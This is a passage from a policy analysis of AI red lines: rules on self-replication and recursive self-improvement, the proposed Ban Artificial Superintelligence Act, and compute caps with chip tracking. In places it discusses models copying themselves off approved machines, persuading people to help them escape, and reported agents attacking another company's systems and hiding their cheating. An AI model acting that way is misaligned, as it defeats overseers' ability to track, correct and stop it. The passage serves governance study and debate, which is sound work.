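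If the drafter restores the words "able to", the rule becomes a limit on capability. Any agent that can type commands into a computer can copy a file, so its ability to copy itself depends mostly on whether it can reach its own weights. Some participants at the London meeting wanted to deny advanced models direct access to the hardware that hosts them. That would replace a vague limit on capability with a rule about access that an engineer can check. But The Future Society records the objection that a capable model might find a backdoor or persuade a person to help it.

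For evidence, an inspector could compare the list of approved machines with hosting companies' records of where the model ran. The threshold can be a single copy on any machine outside the list, because one copy is enough to make more. On approved machines it has to be higher, and any number will be somewhat arbitrary. The rule also needs a minimum level of ability for the systems it covers. Otherwise it would include computer worms, which have copied themselves since the 1980s without any intelligence and are covered by other laws. A drafter could set the minimum by the compute used in training, though compute is only a rough guide to ability.

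The most troublesome word in the sentence is "approval". A year after the Beijing meeting, Clymer and colleagues still found that the "criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear". If agents asked to start 10,000 copies a day and a person spent one minute on each request, the reviews would take 167 hours, or 21 people working eight hours each. Most of them would soon be clicking "yes" without reading. Outsiders would struggle to detect this. The Future Society, discussing autonomous weapons, warns that it will always be difficult to tell whether a human overseer is merely rubber-stamping the machine's proposals.

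A standing approval avoids the queue but makes the rule meaningless. A manager could sign a form in January allowing the model to copy itself whenever its work required, and every copy for the rest of the year would have explicit human approval. Approving tasks instead of copies would be better. Each permission would name the task, the machines, the maximum number of copies and an expiry date, and anything beyond that would need a new signature. An employee could sign for work inside the company, but someone with no stake in finishing the job should sign for copies on anyone else's machines.

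Approval is even harder to pin down in the other half of the Beijing line, on self-improvement. According to Euronews (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the BBC that the company's model Claude already did 80% of its coding. Fortune (2026) reported that people at OpenAI still set research priorities and decide whether to scale or deploy systems, and that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Both companies could therefore claim that humans approve and assist. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* would require authorisation but not assistance, so fully automated research could comply if one person authorised it.

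After a breach of a rule about copying, the urgent task is to find the copies and shut them down. Fines may discourage carelessness, but they cannot recall a model that has spread, so *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* proposes that developers prove in advance that their systems will stay within the line. Its answer on whether the makers of today's language models can do so is "probably they cannot". If strictly enforced, the requirement would turn the rule about copying into a ban on the models themselves.

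The London participants discussed a softer version, in which licensed certifiers would check each company and any that failed could lose its licence to operate. A penalty that severe gives companies a reason to hide accidents, so those that report one promptly should face a lighter penalty.

The last part is the condition for lifting the red line. A rule that allows copying with approval may never need to end, but an outright ban needs such a condition if it is meant to be temporary. The *Statement on Superintelligence* makes lifting its ban depend on scientific and public agreement. Pachocki chose a technical milestone, and in Fauchet's account developers would respect shared limits until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to reach that milestone. For copying, the ceilings could rise once developers had shown that they could find and stop every copy of a model.

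With these choices made, the ten-word sentence becomes something like this:

> Anyone who develops, hosts or runs a frontier model must prevent it from causing itself, or a model of similar ability, to run on machines outside a registered list. On listed machines, the model may start only as many copies as a named person has approved for a stated task and period. It may not start a training run without separate approval. Hosts must keep records and show them to the regulator. A single copy running on an unlisted machine is a breach. Whoever discovers a breach must report it within a day and shut the copy down, and the regulator may suspend the operator's licence. The regulator may raise the limits on the number of copies when developers have shown that they can find and stop every copy.

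This is more than ten times as long as the original, and lawyers could still argue for months about "causing" and "similar ability".

### Bright lines and graded thresholds

L. Rafael Reif, a former president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks AI already has too many long rules. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Needs a Ten Commandments* (2026), he contrasted today's safety frameworks and bills, which few people read, with a code so short that a shepherd and a king could both recite it. He did not expect ten sentences to be enough. But the public can tell when someone has crossed a bright line, meaning a simple limit with no exceptions, and this matters because the campaigners rely mostly on public pressure.

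A bright line is also hard to erode, because any exception is obvious. Under a graded threshold, the requirements tighten as systems become more capable, and someone has to judge at each stage whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's November 2026 proposal works this way. A company can always argue that the next small step is safe, and it will be most tempted to do so when it has a finished model and a rival is about to release one. A former researcher at a frontier company told Field and colleagues that red lines were "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

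Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The group split over whether to set red lines for it, but almost all favoured measures to make the work more transparent. One objected that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the danger people worry about. For example, a regulator can easily check a benchmark score, but a high score doesn't prove that a model could set off runaway self-improvement. Another thought that any threshold fixed in advance would look "pretty silly" in hindsight, and that a ban might block progress that turned out to be harmless.

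Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part. The interviewers also defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response, which is weaker than a limit that nobody may cross, so an absolute prohibition might have had less support. Both sides can cite later events. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and no catastrophe has followed, as the sceptics might have predicted. But the heads of two of those companies, who have seen the results from inside, have asked for development to slow down.

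Holden Karnofsky made a detailed case for graded thresholds in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024). He favours if-then commitments like those in the companies' safety frameworks, under which a developer whose model reaches a dangerous capability, or "tripwire", must delay the model until certain safeguards are in place. This lets companies prepare expensive safeguards without slowing development before the safeguards are needed. His six tripwires include the ability to advise a non-expert on producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon, and the ability to automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it.

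Karnofsky saw that vague tripwires work only while models are weak. A model that cannot answer questions about pathogens is plainly no help to a terrorist, but one that answers them well may or may not be able to guide an amateur through making a weapon. He therefore wanted to pair each tripwire with the hardest test that was practical to run, such as having the model guide an amateur through a safe task of equal difficulty. If the model did well, the developer should assume a strong possibility that it was dangerous and act accordingly. Company thresholds are still not precise enough. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticizes phrases such as "meaningful uplift" for lacking the numbers needed for consistent enforcement.

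The larger the potential catastrophe, the more false alarms are worth accepting. Karnofsky's principle is that safeguards should prevent more expected damage than they cost. If a delay costing C would prevent a catastrophe that would cost H and otherwise has probability p, the delay is worthwhile when p is greater than C/H. Spending $10 billion on a delay to prevent a $100 billion catastrophe is worthwhile if the probability is above 10%. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a probability above 0.1% is enough, even though about 999 in every 1,000 delays at that threshold would prove unnecessary.

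Much of the disagreement comes from how bad people expect the worst AI accident to be. People who expect something like a bad cyberattack want few false alarms and a threshold that can be revised as the evidence changes. People who expect extinction will accept almost any number of false alarms, and they want a fixed threshold because they think a movable one will be moved at the wrong moment.

Bright lines are harder to agree on than graded thresholds. In their long talks on autonomous weapons, governments agreed on some high-level principles in 2019 but remain widely divided over what to prohibit, according to *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026). Companies adopted graded thresholds much faster, partly because they could write their own.

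A bright line works best where an activity has a natural break. Copying has one, because a model is either on the approved machines or somewhere else. An absolute ban on unapproved copying would interfere with very little legitimate activity, since hardly any honest business needs its AI to copy itself onto a stranger's computer. Self-improvement is harder to ban because it has no clear starting point. AI systems already help to train and improve other AI systems, as the London participants observed, so any limit could be criticized as arbitrary. A regulator could demand more checks as people do less of the research. To ban self-improvement outright, it would have to outlaw tools that AI companies use every day, or else choose a threshold and justify it to everyone who has already passed it.

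## Banning superintelligence and self-improving AI by law

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would write a red line into American criminal law. It would permanently outlaw superintelligence, outlaw AI with certain warning signs, and pause advanced development until a new federal department had written rules. People can reasonably disagree about whether a given system is superintelligent, and the warning signs seem to cover AI that companies already use. Casar now favours starting with a ban on recursive self-improvement alone. This would avoid disputes over what counts as superintelligence, but the narrower ban also seems to cover AI already in use.

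### What the bill would forbid

The bill would ban any system that meets either of its two definitions of superintelligence. The first, as described by Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, is a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The second is any AI that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy or disempower humanity.

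Three weeks before Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed a lower threshold. It would have banned AI with capabilities that "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which came close to banning AGI under the name of superintelligence. The introduced bill covers AI that beats people in most domains, which is closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence.

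The summary also covered any system that "can easily be modified" to reach the forbidden level. Without this phrase, a company could train a superintelligence, disable some of its abilities before an inspection and restore them afterwards. But engineers can make a finished model more capable in many ways, such as training it a little further, giving it tools or connecting hundreds of copies into a team. If somebody published a better method in June, a model that was legal in January could become illegal without any change to the model. The developer could not withdraw it if people had already downloaded the weights. The phrase would be fairer if it covered only methods that were known when the developer released the model and that cost less than, say, 1% of the original training.

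The definition based on disempowering humanity is harder to test, because only an actual catastrophe would prove conclusively that a system meets it. A regulator could test some of the necessary skills, such as breaking into computers or persuading people to hand over passwords, but would then have to judge how well the rest of the world would defend itself. The summary counted "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as disempowerment. Undermining a government is much easier than overthrowing one, and a model that writes effective propaganda might meet the definition.

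The bill's list of warning signs is broader than either definition. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", and deployment includes use inside the company. The bill defines such a characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call also lists the capacity to deceive humans, to modify its own functions, and to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

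The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. Outside researchers estimate that GPT-4 took more than that in 2023, so the pause would cover the next model from every leading laboratory. It would begin at once and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. No discovery about safety would be required. A president could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and approving weak rules.

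Stan reports that after the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The company would have to submit plans before starting development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. The department, assisted by an advisory board of experts, would monitor frontier models and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

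The department might have little left to approve. A company could get a charter for a large model only if the model had none of the six traits, and nobody knows how to build a highly capable general model that meets that condition. For example, a model that is very good at programming can speed up AI research, which consists largely of programming. A model that understands people well enough to negotiate for them can probably also deceive them. If the department applied the list strictly, the temporary pause could become permanent for most general-purpose models.

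A person who broke or evaded the prohibitions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company would face forced dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar compare the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison makes sense if superintelligence is as dangerous as they believe, but an inspector can identify plutonium with an instrument and has no equivalent test for superintelligence.

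Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it after the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will control the new Congress, but Trump could veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

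### Would today's AI count as superintelligence?

The best current models have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, but they get some visual questions wrong that most people find easy. If a prosecutor charged the maker of such a model under the wording in the sponsors' summary, the verdict would depend on questions that the wording leaves open.

| Question | Answer that makes the model illegal | Answer that makes it legal |
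|---|---|---|
| Which humans must it match? | A typical adult | The best specialist in each field |
| What is a broad range? | Many different kinds of mental work | Nearly everything people do with their minds, including seeing |
| What counts as matching? | The best result the model can achieve | The result it achieves reliably |

The wording can reasonably be read in two ways. The prosecutor would argue that mathematics, programming, translation, law and writing are a broad range by any ordinary standard, and that the visual mistakes are irrelevant because a broad range need not include every task. The defence would answer that "across" means throughout, that human cognition includes making sense of what one sees, and that a system that fails where a child succeeds does not match it.

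The introduced bill applies to a system that beats people in "most" domains or tasks. This test is less exact than it sounds, because the count depends on how one divides mental abilities into domains. Suppose a model beats people at mathematics, programming and writing, but loses at vision and at planning physical work. It wins in three of five domains, so it is illegal. If an expert witness for the defence splits vision into reading diagrams, counting objects, judging distance and following a moving object, the model wins in three of eight and is legal. The prosecution can then split mathematics into algebra, geometry, number theory and probability, so that the model wins in six of eleven and is illegal again.

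Counting tasks instead of domains does not help, since anyone can invent more tasks. The drafter would have to set a fixed list of tasks, choose which people to compare the system with, and state how often it must succeed. Developers could then keep a model slightly below the human level at enough of the listed tasks to stay legal while it became far more capable at everything else.

Senator Josh Hawley's U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would instead set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. According to Congress Docket's summary, the bill's definition of artificial superintelligence includes long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman cognitive performance. Autonomy is a useful addition because an AI that acts for weeks without supervision is more dangerous than one that only answers questions, although current agents already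 do long tasks alone. A vague definition does less harm in a testing programme than in a law that sends people to prison.

American courts can strike down a criminal law if it is too vague for people to know what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes posing a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and estimate its danger, with no guidance on how much danger was enough. A judge who had to decide whether a trait "could lead to" superintelligence would face a similar problem. However, the Court said a standard such as "substantial risk" could be applied to what somebody had actually done. Prosecutors would be less open to a vagueness challenge if they relied on the six listed traits and on tests of a particular system.

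A law could survive a court challenge and still work badly. Judges tend to resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, so a prosecutor might win only if the system beat people at almost everything. By then it might be too late to prevent the harm. Cautious companies would stay well short of what the law bans, because their executives would not want to risk 20 years in prison over how a court interprets the word "most". Supporters may welcome that effect, but it would restrict law-abiding companies the most.

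Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition for the bill, relays a reply from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. He argues that laws routinely cover categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. He is right about the law. American drug law, for example, bans substances "substantially similar" to certain listed drugs, and chemists testify about whether a new powder is similar enough. But those chemists can compare the powder with a known drug, while there is no known superintelligence to compare a model with. Drug law also relies mainly on a published list, so most cases don't depend on the vague phrase "substantially similar."

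The Department of Artificial Intelligence could supply something like that list. It could publish its tests and passing scores, rule on each planned system, and reserve prison for people who ignored its rulings. Developers would then know what they were allowed to build. But the department would set the limit and could change it. When the sponsors announced the bill, Marcus (2026) complained in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that it was naive about benchmarking and left room for authoritarians to "play games with the rules". A government that can decide which AI is too intelligent could use that power against a company it dislikes.

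The penalties cover recklessness as well as intent, so prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone meant to build a superintelligence. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Reason objects to including it, but hardly anyone sets out to lose control of an AI, so a law limited to intentional violations would miss the accident that the sponsors fear most. Recklessness is a reasonable standard if developers can tell what risk they are taking, but the definitions are so uncertain that they often couldn't.

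### The objection that it bans existing AI

The sponsors' own statements are the best evidence that the bill would outlaw existing systems. Reason quotes their September press release, which said current models can hack into computers by circumventing restrictions and "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list. An earlier announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, said people had recently used AI to create new viruses. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had tried to hide their cheating, which looks like a capacity to deceive humans. By the sponsors' account, some existing models have at least three of the six listed traits, any one of which would make a system illegal.

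Casar told Roll Call that the bill would not pause all AI systems. The pause does apply only above the training threshold, but a separate provision bans precursor traits. That ban also covers possession, so a university that had downloaded a model with strong hacking skills could be breaking the law.

Supporters could answer that the law ought to cover such models. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents were doing. A company that loses track of a thousand agents has a weak claim to keep running them. That position is defensible, but it differs from the one in the bill's title. A voter who supports a ban on superintelligence has not necessarily agreed to outlaw a product her employer uses every day.

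An amendment could exempt models already in use. This would avoid the immediate disruption, but companies would keep their systems that can automate research while new competitors could not build equivalents. A better amendment would set a threshold for each trait, for example by banning models that can carry out a whole research project without human direction. The objection is therefore decisive against the present list of traits but much weaker against a ban on superintelligence itself.

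### The benefits a ban would give up

A permanent ban could also lead to deaths from diseases that superintelligence could cure and people cannot. It could cause further deaths if it slowed economic growth, since wealth pays for medicine and food as well as luxuries. Casar has said that he is excited about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs" and thinks the bill leaves room for them. Aguirre (2026) argues in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* that developers can build controllable tools for curing diseases and scientific discovery without building the systems he wants to halt.

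This reply is partly convincing. A program that predicts how a protein folds does not need to deceive anyone or design its successor. But scientists increasingly use general models to read papers, write code and plan experiments, and those models may have forbidden traits. Narrow tools will provide only some of the benefits, and nobody can say what share.

A calculation shows why the length of the ban matters. Suppose a person has 40 years left to live, superintelligence would make every year twice as good, and building it now carries a 10% chance of killing everyone at once.

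- Building it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 80, or 72 ordinary years.
- Waiting d years and then building it safely is worth d + 2(40 − d), or 80 − d.
- Never building it is worth 40.

Delaying superintelligence is better than building it now as long as the delay is shorter than eight years. Never building it is better only if the chance of catastrophe is above 50%. Someone who cares about future generations should accept a far longer delay. If the benefits would last 1,000 years instead of 40, waiting up to 200 years is worthwhile. The 50% threshold for a permanent ban stays the same because future generations would also lose the benefits.

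If Aguirre's controllable tools provided half the gain, each year of waiting would be worth 1.5 ordinary years. The acceptable delay for the person with 40 years left would then double to 16 years, and a permanent ban would be better once the risk exceeded 25%. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that waiting makes superintelligence safe, which nobody can promise. It still suggests that the lost benefits are a stronger objection to a permanent ban than to a temporary one. Supporters of a permanent ban have to believe that the danger is very large and will stay large, or that most of the benefits are available without superintelligence.

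### Is there a more measured approach?

Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, did not endorse the ban. He said the sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right". According to Roll Call, he had called three weeks earlier for Trump and Xi to reach an enforceable and verifiable deal on AI. Such a deal would be more measured in that the United States would not have to stop alone, but it may be no easier for rivals to reach one than for Congress to pass an Act.

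Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI industry, opposes "a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI" because he thinks it would guarantee that the United States fell behind. He accepts that a pause of several years may be necessary, and he asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023. He prefers a proposal from Aguirre that would let developers continue with narrow tools and with systems well below the frontier in software development, cyberattack and autonomy. They could build something more intelligent, general and autonomous only after demonstrating "with high assurance" to an independent authority that it would remain under control.

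Marcus likes this wording because it gives companies an incentive to solve the safety problem, whereas under a permanent ban a company that solved it would still need Congress to change the law. The wording also puts the burden of proof on the developer and avoids the need to decide whether a system is superintelligent. But the regulator would still have to measure intelligence, generality and autonomy to know when a system exceeds the present frontier. And people who believe no demonstration could be good enough will see the wording as a way to eventually approve what they want to prevent.

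The sponsors' strongest reply to calls for moderation is that AI companies have not acted on their own promises. In their announcement, they quote earlier commitments by Meta to "stop development", by OpenAI to "halt further development" and by Anthropic to "pause the scaling" if safeguards fell behind, and say that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to keep them. OpenAI has since reported pausing work on its most capable models, but it chose when to pause and can resume whenever it wants. Casar told reporters that letting companies follow their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

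A few people inside those companies agree with him. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher on OpenAI's Safety Systems team, supported the bill because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who works on software at Google DeepMind, considered an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. He also told Fortune that a ban would be positive "for the foreseeable future", which is closer to Marcus's long pause than to a permanent prohibition. Both men represent only themselves, but their endorsements carry some weight because they have backed a ban on something their employers may want to build.

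Supporters of a similar ban in Britain argue that a country can protect itself by acting alone if the danger is greatest where the system runs. One legislator, whom the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes, described superintelligence as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" that could seize critical infrastructure. The argument holds for some accidents, but OpenAI's agents reached another company's computers over the internet, and a more capable system could do the same from abroad. A national ban reduces the number of places where control can fail, but it doesn't protect the country from failures elsewhere.

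### The feedback loop behind self-improvement

In early November 2026 Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X, short for recursive self-improvement. He then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against it would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. Unlike the ban on superintelligence, his ban would be temporary, applying "until we have better control on the situation". On 28 September, four days after his colleague Aguirre called for a halt, Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's director of policy, had asked for immediate limits on the use of RSI.

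Banning only self-improvement has advantages. A few laboratories already do this work, so legislators can ask to see it. Hospitals and accountants could keep using AI. The ban would also address the part of the problem that gives everyone else the least time to react.

The danger is that each round of research could be shorter than the last. Suppose the first takes 12 months and each new model doubles the speed of research. The following rounds would take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, and the total would never exceed 24 months. If a regulator reviewed models once a year, one round would be finished by the first review and all the others by the second.

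Progress may instead get harder. If each round doubles the speed of research but the next requires three times as much of it, the rounds take 12, 18 and 27 months. The rounds get shorter only if AI speeds up research by more than the amount of research needed grows. Experiments also need computers and take time to run, which limits how much a faster researcher can achieve. The calculation with ever shorter rounds is therefore a warning about what could happen rather than a forecast.

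Some evidence suggests that the self-improvement loop has started. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Reason reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. But one doubling in speed is consistent with both calculations, because it does not show whether the next round will be faster still. Well-specified tasks are also the easiest for AI.

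### Where the line could go

AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so a ban on any AI contribution to AI research would stop their work at once. Few people, however, would defend letting a system design, train and release its successors unsupervised. Between these extremes, an engineer may ask an agent to fix a program or run an experiment she designed. The agent may suggest ten experiments and let her choose. Later it may choose them itself and report the results once a week. Each step saves time and looks like a small change from the one before.

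The Sanders–Casar bill does not make clear which step toward self-improving AI goes too far. Casar cited the bill when he was asked on the podcast how a ban would work, but Reason magazine points out that the phrase "recursive self-improvement" appears in it only once, without a definition. Its wording on automating or greatly accelerating AI research could cover an agent that runs a single experiment. The Beijing scientists' red line is looser, since it allows self-improvement that people approve and assist. A pared-down bill needs a limit that an inspector can measure, and there are at least four candidates.

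| Measure | What an inspector would need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human share of research decisions | Records of who chose each experiment | Small decisions swamp important ones |
| Speed-up of research | A comparison with research done without AI | The comparison soon becomes unrealistic |
| Rate of capability gain | Regular tests of the newest models, including internal ones | Shows the problem after it has begun |
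| Human sign-off for each new model | A dated approval from a named person | The person may approve everything |

The share of decisions made by humans comes closest to measuring what people fear, which is research that nobody directs. But a simple count means little. If agents make 9,990 choices about software settings and people make ten choices about which models to train, the human share is 0.1%, although people still control the programme. An inspector could instead weight each decision by the compute it commits. If people chose the experiments that used 90% of the compute, they would count as mostly in charge. But a company could raise this figure by having an employee approve whatever the agent recommends.

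The speed-up of research measures the self-improvement loop more directly. It is easily confused with the share of code that AI writes, which companies like to publish. If programming takes half the time in a project and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project takes 55% as long as before, a speed-up of only about 1.8 times. A laboratory could measure the speed-up by randomly assigning similar projects to teams with and without AI. This experiment becomes less informative every year, because researchers lose the habit of working without AI and some projects become impossible without it. The company would also be running an experiment whose result determines whether it must stop, so it would have an incentive to understate the speed-up by giving the better engineers to the teams without AI.

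If a ban on self-improving AI were based on the rate of capability gain, a company could not evade it by having humans sign off on work done by AI, because the rate does not depend on who did the work. Amodei's proposed speed limits would need a similar measure. It would also catch dangerous jumps in capability with other causes, such as a better algorithm that a person invented. That is a strength if the aim is to give society time, but it would be odd for a ban on self-improvement to penalize a human invention.

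A legal limit on how fast AI models improve works only if regulators test them often enough, and faster self-improvement requires more frequent tests. Suppose the law allows a model's score on some scale of ability to double every six months, and a regulator tests every three months. The score of a permitted model would grow by a factor of 1.4 between tests. If a model improved four times as fast, its score would grow by a factor of 4, reaching nearly three times the legal limit before anyone noticed. Testing every three weeks would keep the excess to about 30%.

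Human sign-off is the simplest requirement to enforce because an inspector can ask for the document. Approval is a weak protection against copying because agents might make thousands of requests a day, but laboratories train far fewer frontier models, so a reviewer could spend weeks on each. The reviewer should be independent of the developer and have the power to refuse. The Sanders–Casar bill would require companies to submit a plan before development and get final approval before public release. But a new model begins to speed up research when the laboratory first uses it internally, perhaps months before any customer sees it, so a rule on self-improvement needs to require approval at that point.

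A law could combine two of these measures. An outside reviewer would have to approve every new frontier model before it did any AI research, and if capabilities suddenly began to improve faster, further approvals would stop until the company had explained why. This would not be a strict ban on self-improvement, because the loop could continue with a person checking every round, but each round would last at least as long as the review. If every review took three months, a company could complete at most four rounds a year, however fast its AI worked.

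That guarantee depends on what counts as a new model. A developer could make its AI much more capable without asking for approval by continuing to train the same model or by improving the software that coordinates its agents. So the law would need to require a fresh review after a set amount of additional training or a set gain in test scores. The law would also leave open a slower route to superintelligence, in which people do most of the research and use ever larger computers. Preventing superintelligence altogether would require a second limit to cover that route.

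## Limiting computing power and checking the limit

A cap on compute would cover the slower route to superintelligence, through ever larger computers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty based on such a cap in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. They would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but settled for compute because a developer can calculate it before training starts.

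Large amounts of compute are also hard to hide, because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips that few companies can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced chips, that ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing their circuits, and that three firms supply their fast memory. Researchers often count AI chips in units of Nvidia's H100, which can do about 10^15 operations a second. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, all of which the operator has to remove as heat.

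### Counting the operations

A common estimate of the compute used in training is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that it trains on. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 10^11 parameters and 1.5 × 10^13 tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

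Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token, and a law has to specify which ones count. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training compute, correctly calculated from the parameters in use, is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, but counting all the parameters gives 6 × 10^25, eighteen times as much.

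### Duties and caps

Developers may exceed the compute thresholds already in force if they meet certain legal duties. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, so its developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. In California, developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP must publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents, and the largest developers must also publish a safety framework.

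A cap forbids the training run itself, so an error in setting it matters more. A duty that starts at too low a level creates unnecessary paperwork for some harmless models, while a cap at that level would prevent anyone from building them. Koopmanschap and Barten compared four proposals with caps: the institute's draft, a plan by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues for a global "pause button", *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

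| Proposal | Licence or monitoring above | Ban above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10^25 FLOP |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |

The strictest proposed cap is a thousandth of the loosest, although all of them are meant to prevent superintelligence. Nobody knows how much computing power superintelligence would take, so each cap partly reflects how much its drafters would give up for safety.

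### The draft international agreement

The institute published its draft in November 2025. The main cap of 10^24 FLOP is below the roughly 4 × 10^24 used for DeepSeek-R1, released that January, so new general models would have to use less compute than existing ones. Companies could keep running their existing models but could use no more than 10^23 FLOP to train them further.

For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to disclose its code, its data and an estimate of the compute, and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. A technical body could pause a run that showed worrying signs, or allow exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would not need permission.

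The rules on hardware would apply to any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Such clusters would have to be in declared facilities, though private owners could keep the chips and use them remotely. Each country would have 120 days to submit a register of its clusters' locations, chip types, quantities and any serial numbers, and would update it at least every 90 days. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and even broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

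The 120-day deadline looks optimistic. Under the draft's own timetable, authorities have one day to find clusters above 10,000 H100s, 100 days to find those above 100, and two years to find the smallest.

The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods for general AI, training spread across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to monitor. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and a new idea could come from any of those people.

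An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would run the agreement. Any member country could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, and the host would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the council would decide by consensus, so either power could block an inspection of itself. This is a serious weakness, since these are the two countries most able to cheat. If one blocked an inspection, the other would have to rely on its own intelligence services and, as a last resort, on the sabotage or military strikes that the draft permits.

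The agreement has no end date. Possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, which could take decades. The drafters accept that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the agreement.

### Finding the chips

New chips are relatively easy to track because they come from so few factories, but chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch had matched only 15% of the total to particular facilities, though it was looking only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for after further tracing, and 1% of those would be enough for a 10,000-chip site.

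Satellites can find a site of that size by its cooling equipment, because the chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres and few buildings that small have rows of cooling towers. But a site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images for data centres found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better.

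Electricity records also help identify data centres, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. But cryptocurrency mines, aluminium smelters and paper mills have similarly steady demand, and a state trying to hide a site would be unlikely to provide honest records.

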